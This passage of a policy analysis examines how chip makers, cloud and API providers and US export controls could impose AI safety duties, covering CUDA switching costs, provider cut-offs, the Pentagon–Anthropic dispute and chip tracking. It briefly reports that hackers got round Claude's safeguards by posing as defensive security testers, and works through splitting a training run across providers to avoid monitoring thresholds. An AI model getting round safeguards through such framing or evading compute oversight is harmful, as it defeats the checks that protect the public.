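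In July, months before the investor presentation, AMD (2026) announced that Anthropic would deploy up to two gigawatts of AMD's next-generation chips and that AMD would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* reports that OpenAI, which has the right to buy up to 10% of AMD's stock, had already been running its models on AMD's new systems for three months. Shan and colleagues calculate that similar stock deals could return about 105% of the price of the chips to OpenAI and Meta, if AMD's shares rise far enough and the two companies buy enough chips. These orders are good evidence that switching is technically possible, but weak evidence that it is cheap, since AMD may be paying much of the cost.

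Engineers disagree about how much easier AI agents have made it to replace CUDA. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it* reports a claim by Jeremy Nixon, founder of the startup Infinity, that his team used agents to build CUDA-like software for the chipmaker D-Matrix in about 10 hours. Bing Xu, who sold his last chip-software company to Nvidia, replies that "verification is the biggest bottleneck". Chris Lattner, whose company Modular sells software that works across chips, calls the excitement "very overblown" because writing code is a small part of preparing software for real use. Lattner's scepticism is more persuasive because he would benefit if customers left CUDA.

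Xu's point fits the evidence from AMD. Each agent needs chips to test its code on, and Shan and colleagues found that AMD's software teams had less than a tenth of the stable computing capacity that Nvidia's had. Nvidia can also use agents to improve CUDA, and says it does. *Making LLMs Optimize Multi-Scenario CUDA Kernels Like Experts* (2026) found that agents could sometimes match Nvidia's hand-tuned libraries, so CUDA may keep improving while its rivals catch up. AMD has one advantage, which is that agents can read and repair its open-source software, while some of Nvidia's most important libraries are closed.

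### Rewriting software to escape its licence

Agents can also rewrite a program for the same chips just to escape its licence terms. The rewrite of chardet under a more permissive licence in March 2026 started a wider argument about whether such rewrites make licences pointless.

12 Grams of Carbon's *Open source maintainers need an answer to AI clean rooms* argues that AI clean-room rewrites make licence files "effectively worthless". In a traditional clean-room rewrite, one team studies a program and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the code builds a new program from it. This used to take months of skilled work, but now one AI session can write the specification and another can write the program. The essay cites a programmer who used OpenAI's Codex to translate about 512,000 lines of leaked code from Anthropic's Claude Code into another programming language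 overnight.

Meeker thinks such predictions are badly exaggerated. She points out that companies could always rewrite copyleft software, and that cheaper rewriting doesn't remove the later costs. A company that replaced Linux to avoid the GPL would have to maintain its own operating system, find its own security flaws and train every new engineer, so complying with the GPL is usually easier. She also argues that companies share improvements mainly because collaboration saves them money, and that the threat of lawsuits has mattered little for years.

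Her argument is strong for the GPL but weaker for a safety duty. The GPL often asks a company only to publish code, and the company gets other people's improvements in return. A duty to spend $20 million on tests brings no such benefit. The $258,000 she cites as a reason not to keep a private fork would be a small expense by comparison.

12 Grams of Carbon concedes that the legal theory behind AI clean rooms is untested. The AI's training data may have included the original code, in which case neither session is clean and a court might treat the result as a derivative work. 12 Grams of Carbon's own licences now include a clause that counts any AI-made program with the same function as derivative. The clause probably has little effect by itself, because a licence can't extend copyright to a program's function.

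Agents would be more useful for maintaining a fork of a permissively licensed framework than for creating one. The developers of a PyTorch fork couldn't copy code from version 2.16 without accepting its safety duty, but an agent could read a description of each new feature and write new code for it. The fork would then need fewer engineers to keep up with PyTorch. A small library under a safety licence would be even easier to replace, since an agent might rewrite all of it in a few days.

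### How much leverage Nvidia keeps

Making code cheaper to write removes only part of the cost of leaving CUDA. Suppose that $80 million of the invented $200 million switching cost goes to writing code, and the other $120 million to testing, tuning and maintenance. If agents made the writing 95% cheaper, switching would still cost $124 million, about six times as much as a $20 million safety duty. Testing, tuning and maintenance would also have to become 87% cheaper before leaving cost no more than complying.

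Nvidia's threat would weaken somewhat well before then. If the penalty for a breach is having to replace CUDA, Nvidia would have to punish about 16% of breaches, up from 10%, to make the duty worth obeying.

Demand for AI chips is growing so fast that Nvidia and AMD can both sell more, so although Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in a year, that doesn't prove its customers can't leave. Meta buys from both and also designs its own chips, partly to avoid depending on one supplier. Meta and Anthropic have already done much of the work needed to switch some of their workloads, and Google depends on Nvidia even less. Nvidia therefore has the least leverage over some of the developers with the most capable models.

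Even those developers would struggle to leave quickly, because they can't run AMD's software on the Nvidia chips they already own. Anthropic signed its agreement with AMD in July 2026 but won't begin deploying the first gigawatt of chips until the first half of 2027. The CUDA licence gives a developer 30 days to fix a breach, so a company that relied on Nvidia for most of its computing would probably have to comply first and look for other chips afterwards.

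## Cloud and API providers that restrict or cut off customers

A company that sells access to a model through an API can refuse a developer's next request, and a cloud provider can switch off the machines the developer rents. Nvidia, by contrast, would usually have to give 30 days' notice before ending a developer's CUDA licence, and might then need a court to stop the developer from using its copy of the software.

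These providers also know much more about their users, including an account name and a payment method. An API provider's computers process every prompt, so it can run software that looks for signs of misuse. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but generally promises not to look at the customer's data. Both can change their terms for everyone by posting a new policy, and customers have no old copy to keep using instead. Providers lose most of these advantages when they install a model inside systems that the customer controls, as Anthropic did for the US military.

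### What the terms require

The main providers' AI policies consist mostly of bans, but they contain more positive duties than the licences of CUDA or PyTorch. The versions in force at the end of 2025 compare as follows:

| Provider | Example of a ban | Duties on customers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Weapons that kill without human control | Assess risks, test, and keep human oversight when AI makes consequential decisions; answer Amazon's questions about use |
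| Microsoft | Tracking people without their consent | Test applications thoroughly, limit inputs and outputs, keep human oversight, and give users a way to report problems |
| Google | Getting round safety filters | Human supervision of automated decisions in high-risk fields |
| OpenAI | Developing weapons | Human review of high-stakes decisions; a licensed professional's involvement in tailored medical or legal advice |
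| Anthropic | Developing weapons | Professional review of high-risk advice to consumers, and disclosure that AI helped produce it |

Microsoft's duty to test is the closest of these to what AI safety proposals need, though "thoroughly" doesn't specify how much testing is enough. The company that writes letters for clinics could meet most of the other duties by having a doctor read each letter before it goes out. The company's provider would find it hard to tell whether the doctor had read them, because the reading happens at the clinic.

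The duties that Amazon and Microsoft impose apply to customers who use their AI services. A developer that rents 30,000 bare chips from Amazon to train its own model has to follow Amazon's general rules against crime and abuse, but those rules don't require a safety test. The letter-writing company may therefore have to do more safety work for its cloud provider than the developer of a leading model does.

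### Customers that lost access

In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The company opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

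Microsoft hadn't discovered the surveillance, and an earlier review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had broken Microsoft's terms. Smith said the new review had relied on Microsoft's business records, not the customer's data, and that the Guardian had sources Microsoft couldn't reach. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved up to 8,000 terabytes of data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first article, and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. The cut-off probably caused the unit some trouble, but it may not have ended the surveillance.

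API providers are better placed to notice misuse. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, using Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations. They had got round Claude's safeguards by presenting the work as defensive security testing. Anthropic spent ten days investigating and banned the accounts as it found them, but a few of the attacks had already succeeded.

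Earlier that month, Anthropic had barred any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries where it doesn't sell its services, such as China. The rule applied wherever the customer operated and however it used Claude. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to build competing models. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A provider will therefore sometimes give up revenue for a security policy, though this one also protected Anthropic from competitors.

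These cases show that providers do cut off customers, and can do so quickly. They don't show how much harm this prevents, because a customer may switch to another provider. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler over violent posts. A judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, but Parler was back online with another host about a month later. Public cases also tend to involve famous customers or dramatic misuse, and they don't show how many customers behaved better to avoid losing their accounts.

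### Distillation and resold access

A ban on Chinese-controlled customers works only if the provider knows who its customers are. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million answers from Claude and train their own models on them. That averages fewer than 700 answers per account, which a normal customer could easily reach. Few of the accounts would have looked suspicious alone, so Anthropic had to find patterns across many of them.

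On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation is legal and common, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build competing models. In July, Chinese officials had defended distillation to US officials as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments, according to a Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026).

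Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen model. A provider could stop a project like this only by acting within the first few thousand requests, because the answers remain useful after it closes the account.

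OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024, before it released o1. But Microsoft still offered OpenAI's models to some Chinese customers through its own cloud, so some of the use that Reuters found may have been authorised. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, carried in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that Chinese military researchers had also trained systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

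Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. So even a perfect ban on distillation might not stop Chinese developers from catching up.

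Other customers buy access from someone who already has it. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had warned of a marked rise in attacks since September. The attackers had paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. When a customer buys through a reseller, the provider may know only the reseller's account. It can close that account, but it can't impose a safety duty on a buyer it can't identify, and a buyer who is hiding their identity is unlikely to submit test results.

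### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Powerful customers may also fight a provider's restrictions openly. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and the company believed that existing law didn't account for what AI could do in surveillance.

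On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude from military systems within 180 days.

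The Pentagon was worried about Anthropic's leverage. Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with the company, wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the Pentagon's position and argues that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system. The worry is reasonable, because a military can't stop to negotiate mid-operation.

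But Anthropic had much less control than Michael had suggested. Once it delivered a model for military systems, it couldn't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Its two restrictions were purely contractual. In the California case, the government eventually stopped citing the danger of a sudden shutdown and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled in its favour on 27 August. She held that openly insisting on contract terms did not fall under the law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*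 (2026) notes that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion. This designation rested on a 2018 law that covers the risk of "any person" manipulating a product to deny its function. The majority held that the law doesn't require a bad motive, so it judged Anthropic's conduct without regard to its reasons. Anthropic said it had no kill switch, but the judges replied that it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions for ever.

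Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant the law for deceptive sabotage, not for a contractor that honestly enforces its terms. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling lets the government coerce suppliers.

The two rulings can both stand because they interpret different laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The rulings conflict more directly over why the government acted. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that it had responded to the company's refusal to accept an essential contract term.

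On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it acts, the designation under the 2018 law stands. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, though it acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions".

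The dispute has been expensive for Anthropic. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Government lawyers later said the California designation was narrower than Hegseth's announcement had suggested. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the lawyers said military contractors could still use Claude for other work.

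If the D.C. Circuit's reasoning stands, it could affect owners of other AI software. Suppose Nvidia made access to new versions of CUDA conditional on safety tests. The Pentagon could argue that Nvidia was threatening to deny it a function, and Nvidia's good intentions wouldn't be a defence. The 2018 law concerns government purchases, so Nvidia could still impose the condition on private customers. It could also exempt the military, but then the safety obligation would no longer apply to everyone.

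### Using clouds to enforce public rules

A government could instead tell cloud providers which duties to enforce, much as it requires banks to identify customers and report suspicious payments. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, proposes that cloud providers keep records of large AI projects, help verify that developers follow the rules, and refuse service to those that don't. Under a law requiring safety frameworks, for example, a provider could check that a developer had published one before renting it enough chips to train a very large model. The government wouldn't need a copyright claim, and the duty would apply whether the developer used PyTorch or JAX.

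In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, make sure their foreign resellers did the same, and report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The identification rules came from President Trump's 2021 order, and the reporting rule from President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The department hadn't issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The 2021 order remained in force, so the identification rules had a stronger legal basis than the reporting rule.

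Another Commerce Department proposal, from September 2024, would have required US developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It also depended on Biden's order. California's SB 1047 bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a very large model, and to be able to shut down those customers' machines. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The AI safety law he signed a year later, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks but doesn't impose these duties on cloud providers.

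Cloud records could show who was using the chips, which Nvidia couldn't learn from its sales in the earlier CUDA example. Suppose a customer rents the 30,000 chips from that example. They would take 96 days to perform 10^26 operations at 40% of capacity, and about 39 days even at full capacity. The provider could therefore wait until day 39 and then ask the customer what it was doing, without reading any of its data.

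A customer could defeat this check by renting 7,500 chips from each of four providers. Each provider's chips would need at least 154 days to reach 10^26 operations, so no provider would have reason to ask before the training run finished on day 96. Splitting the work would make training slower and more difficult, but a developer with something to hide might accept that. To detect the split, providers would have to report smaller projects to a government office that could add them up.

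### Objections to relying on providers

Customer identification affects many people who will never train a large model, because a cloud provider has to check where all its customers come from to find the foreign ones. Reports on training runs would also give the government commercially valuable information about developers' plans. A provider could limit the intrusion by using only billing records, but it couldn't tell from them whether a customer had run a safety test. Microsoft's review of the Israeli unit had the same weakness, because the company wouldn't look at the unit's data.

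Providers can also cut off customers for reasons that have little to do with safety. In June 2025 Anthropic gave the coding company Windsurf less than a week's notice before cutting most of its direct access to Claude, amid reports that OpenAI would buy the company. In August Anthropic cut off OpenAI, which it accused of breaking its terms. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was normal in the industry. Microsoft suspended services to Nayara, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, in July 2025 after the EU imposed sanctions. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

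If the letter-writing company lost its model without warning, clinics would have to go back to writing their own letters. A fair system would need published standards, notice and an appeal, which would slow enforcement. An exception for emergencies could preserve some speed, but the provider would still have to decide what counted as an emergency.

Competition weakens any duty that only one provider imposes. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In the earlier model of compliance, a customer that can easily move has a low switching cost (S), so even a modest safety duty may drive it away. Providers could agree to impose the same duty, but they would face the same antitrust problems as the PyTorch Foundation's board. A law could instead bind every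 provider in a country, though customers might still move abroad.

Some developers, including Google, Meta and xAI, train models on their own hardware and don't need a cloud provider. Epoch AI estimates that five companies own 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, but cloud providers could supervise less than that because the figure includes machines that Google and Meta use themselves. Google, which is also a cloud provider, would be reporting on its own training runs. Providers also have no control over people who run downloaded models on their own computers, although these people can do much less with a few chips than a large developer can with thousands. To bind the largest hardware owners, a government would have to regulate them directly or attach conditions to the chips they buy.

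## Export controls that follow upstream technology

The United States already attaches legal conditions to AI chips, even when a foreign company makes them abroad for a foreign customer. Its foreign direct product rule covers certain goods made with US technology or software. The rule is the closest existing law to a duty that passes from an upstream tool to whatever people build with it. But US officials have used it mainly to keep technology from rival countries, and hardly at all to make AI safer.

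### A chip designed with US software and made in Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* contains several versions of the rule, which mostly work in the same way:

1. Somebody uses a listed type of technology or software that is subject to US export law.
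2. The result is a foreign-made item that is the "direct product" of that technology or software, or that comes from a factory whose essential equipment is.
3. The item is going to a country or customer that the rule covers, and the seller usually has to know this.
4. The item then falls under US export law, and the seller may need an export licence. This is a government permit and has nothing to do with a software licence.

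In October 2023 BIS applied one version, known as footnote 4, to two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries. One was Moore Threads, which has its own tool for converting CUDA programs. Suppose Moore Threads designs a chip with software from the US company Synopsys and orders it from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

Much chip-design software is classified as 3D991, which is on the rule's list of inputs. The chip is the foreign-made product, and TSMC knows that its customer is a listed company. TSMC therefore needs a US licence to send the chips, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. TSMC has operations in the United States, but the rule would apply equally to a manufacturer that had none and had never signed a contract with Synopsys.

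Moore Threads couldn't avoid the rule by switching to Chinese design software. The rule also covers chips from a factory whose essential equipment is a direct product of listed US technology, and TSMC's factories depend on US equipment. Copyright in the design software wouldn't extend nearly as far.

### How the rule grew

BIS turned the rule against a single company in 2020, when it covered chips that any firm made for Huawei with US technology, software or equipment. It has since extended the rule several times:

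| Date | Foreign-made items | Customers or destinations |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Items made with listed US technology | Huawei and its listed affiliates |
| Early 2022 | A wide range of goods | Russia and Belarus |
| October 2022 | Advanced AI chips, parts for supercomputers, and items for certain listed companies | China |
| October 2023 | Advanced AI chips | More countries, and companies based in China wherever they operate |
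| December 2024 | Chipmaking equipment, including some that merely contains a chip made with US technology | China, other countries under US arms embargoes, and listed chipmakers |
| January 2025 | Advanced AI chips | Worldwide |

Under the worldwide version, US law covers the chips wherever they are, so BIS can decide which sales need an export licence. BIS kept this version when it formally repealed most of the January 2025 rule in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

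### The software that BIS withheld for 40 days

In May 2025 BIS applied export law directly to upstream software by sending letters to the three leading suppliers of chip-design software, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, requiring them to get a licence for sales to China. Together they had more than 70% of the Chinese market for such software, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025). These letters let BIS impose a licence requirement without publishing a new rule. BIS had usually used them to restrict sales to particular customers, so Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) called their use against a whole country novel.

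Chinese companies could keep running the software they had already installed, but the suppliers couldn't send them updates or patches. A software owner who stops supporting old copies has much the same power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could go further where customers rent their software. In December 2024 it had clarified that its controls also cover certain software keys, the codes that let a customer use a program, so a supplier might have to refuse to renew a key.

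BIS's letter to Cadence was dated 23 May. BIS withdrew the requirements on 2 July, and Synopsys (2025) announced the same day that it was working to restore access. BIS had said the software posed an unacceptable risk of military use in China, yet it dropped the restrictions after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to US companies. If officials were willing to trade away a safety duty in the same way, a developer might do better to wait than to comply.

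That October, China announced broad new controls on exports of rare earths and related technology. President Trump responded by threatening controls on "any and all critical software" from 1 November (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Announces Additional 100% China Tariff, Tech Controls*, 2025). *U.S. Eyes Retaliatory Software Controls Amid China Trade Tensions* (Husna, 2025) reported that one plan under consideration would have covered goods containing or made with US software, from laptops to jet engines. Under that plan, almost any US program could have triggered export controls. The two governments reached a truce before the deadline, and the software controls never took effect.

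### Compliance and evasion

Foreign companies obey the rule, at least when they know who the customer is. TSMC, for example, stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. But in October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made component in one of Huawei's AI processors. TSMC had reportedly made it for another Chinese company, Sophgo.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which gave chip manufacturers new procedures for checking customers. Manufacturers must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise. In November 2026, BIS reduced the number of ways to overcome that presumption. A safety rule could similarly presume that anyone who rents 30,000 chips is training a very large model unless the customer proves otherwise.

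The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes several lawful ways around the controls. Huawei sold its phone business Honor in November 2020, and Honor could then deal with US suppliers again because BIS never listed it. Other companies stockpiled chips and equipment before new rules took effect. After BIS restricted Nvidia's best chips in 2022, Nvidia made versions for China that stayed within the limit by exchanging data with each other at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. DeepSeek used one of them, the H800, for its language model. A safety obligation that began at 10^26 operations would probably lead some developers to keep training runs just below that threshold.

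Some companies broke the law. In July 2025, the month it regained access to the Chinese market, Cadence pleaded guilty over sales of design tools to China's National University of Defense Technology between 2015 and 2021. It paid about $213 million in penalties. Punishment took years even though Cadence is a US company and BIS had publicly listed the university as a restricted customer in 2015.

Nobody knows what share of AI chip sales complies with export controls. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, calls it "indisputable" that AI chips are reaching China and other unauthorised countries, but says the exact volume is unknown.

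### Why open frameworks are mostly exempt

Export controls do much less to restrict the frameworks. The regulations exclude published software, meaning software that anyone can get "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* explains that this exempts most open-source code, which would include PyTorch and JAX. Software used to make a product can trigger the versions of the direct product rule that cover AI chips only if the software is itself subject to US export law. Published software isn't, so using PyTorch can't bring a product under those rules.

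A safety licence could accidentally end the exemption. If the PyTorch Foundation let people share version 2.16 only with developers who had completed an audit, it would restrict further dissemination, and the software might no longer count as published. A clause that required users to run tests but let anyone share the code would be less likely to end the exemption.

BIS could also narrow the exemption for published software. It already controls some published encryption software and online files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. Similar controls on AI frameworks would be much harder to enforce because millions of people have copies. They would also face a constitutional challenge, since a US appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

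Sanctions can affect open-source developers even when export controls don't apply to their code. inno3's *Articulation of export control regulations (FR/EU/USA/CH)* describes how the Linux project removed 11 Russian developers from its list of maintainers in October 2024. The developers lost their official roles, but anyone in Russia could still download Linux.

CUDA is free to download, but its licence limits redistribution, so it probably doesn't count as published. US export law would then apply to it, though not every user would necessarily need an export licence. Nvidia's *Export Regulations* lets customers look up the classification of individual products by part number but gives no general classification for CUDA. Nvidia has classed one CUDA-based product, for mobile networks, as EAR99. Items in this category aren't specifically listed, and companies can send them to most customers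 without an export licence.

Most of the inputs that trigger the direct product rule are technology and software for designing or making chips, computers and communications equipment. Training a model with CUDA therefore doesn't, by itself, bring the model under US export law. For that to happen, BIS would have to add CUDA to the rule's inputs and trained models to its products. It came close to adding trained models in January 2025, when it controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, including some that developers trained abroad on chips made with US technology. It removed that control in November 2026.

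### Permission in exchange for security

The model-weight control was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. BIS planned to require export licences for advanced chips across most of the world and to judge applications partly by the "security requirements agreed to by the recipient". The United States and 18 partner countries would have been exempt. Most other countries would have faced limits on the computing power they could import, though their data centres could have gained approval in advance by meeting security conditions.

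This has much the same structure as a safety licence, since a foreign company would have got access to upstream technology in return for changing how it operated. But the conditions were meant to stop people from stealing or diverting chips and models, so a company could have met them while training a dangerous model in a very secure building.

The diffusion rule also provides no evidence that companies would have complied with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms that it never did. The Trump administration moved towards individual deals. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting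 requirements.

Two months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened a conditional route for selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires exporters to show that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers and has physical security. Exporters must also identify certain remote users of the chips. An independent US laboratory with no financial stake in the buyer or seller has to test a sample from every shipment. The rule sets qualifications for these private laboratories and lets BIS disqualify them, which provides the outside auditors that Vendrov and Kozak's audit clause needed. However, the laboratories check only the chips' performance, not what anyone trains on them.

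Another condition covers models trained on the exported chips. If the buyer rents out its chips, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will transfer such models to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. The rule doesn't depend on whether copyright protects a model's weights. It is probably the best precedent for a duty that begins with an upstream product and continues to apply to the trained model, though BIS would still have to learn about a transfer to enforce the rule.

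The November 2026 rule also applies to people who had no part in the original sale. A data centre anywhere in the world may need an export licence if it gives companies based in China, or in other countries under US arms embargoes, more than a set amount of computing power. It may need one even if it starts renting to them long after buying the chips. The licence requirement doesn't cover commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops.

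BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed that accounts for numerical precision. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips. At the speed and 40% utilisation in the earlier examples, 760 chips would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. A developer therefore can't easily avoid the rule by dividing a large project among several providers. If it rented 7,500 chips from each of four providers, it would be far above the threshold at every one. BIS also counts the chips in linked data centres together.

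### Checking where a chip is

None of these conditions works if BIS doesn't know where the chips are. CSET thinks the best solution combines physical inspections with "pings", in which a server at a known location sends a signal and times the chip's reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away:

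maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km.

Slow equipment can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer. CSET concluded that such a system would have a feasible but significant cost and would give investigators useful leads. It also found serious shortcomings, which it thought policymakers had neglected. CSET recommended that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

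The proposed Chip Security Act would require location checks for advanced chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm this.

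On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI computing ("neoclouds") to verify where their chips are. They will have to use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software so that BIS can audit the locations, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026) noted that Huang was due to answer questions from Congress that week about how Nvidia's chips had ended up in China.

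Nvidia will therefore impose a monitoring duty on customers before any law requires it to. The timing suggests that political pressure strongly influenced the decision. The decision is good evidence that a government can act through an upstream owner. However, location software can't show whether a chip is training a dangerous model or recommending films. A safety duty would need the operator's records, or software that reported much more about how customers used their chips.

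### Could BIS require safety tests?

BIS issued the H200 rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The law lets BIS require licences for exports, shipments between foreign countries, and transfers within a foreign country. BIS can make such rules without asking for public comment first.

BIS could probably use the same law to require foreign buyers of advanced chips to test their models for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, since it cited both dangers in the diffusion rule. It would have a weaker case for making the company that writes letters to patients test for medical errors, because the law concerns national security and foreign policy. Collecting money from buyers could also raise legal problems. The Congressional Research Service notes that the law bars BIS from charging for export licences and that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. These restrictions cast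 doubt on the government's 2025 plan to take 15% of the proceeds from certain chip sales to China. Making the buyer pay a private laboratory for a safety test would be easier to defend, because the government wouldn't receive the money.

The law's main weakness for this purpose is that it regulates only exports. A US company that trains a model on its own chips in Texas generally isn't exporting anything. The five companies that own most of the world's AI computing capacity are all American, so a safety duty attached to export licences would miss much of the most important training. Congress would need to pass a separate law for domestic developers.

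| | Safety duty in a software licence | Safety duty in an export control |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to obey | People who accept the terms or need permission to copy | Anyone who exports or transfers the item, including foreigners who signed nothing |
| Training inside the United States | Covered | Mostly not covered |
| Penalty | Loss of the licence, damages, perhaps a court order | Fines, up to 20 years in prison, and loss of access to US goods |
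| Who can drop the duty | The software's owner | The US government |

The criminal penalties are less of a threat to people US authorities can't arrest. A foreign company may worry more about losing its US suppliers, so the government's power, like Nvidia's, depends partly on how hard those suppliers are to replace.

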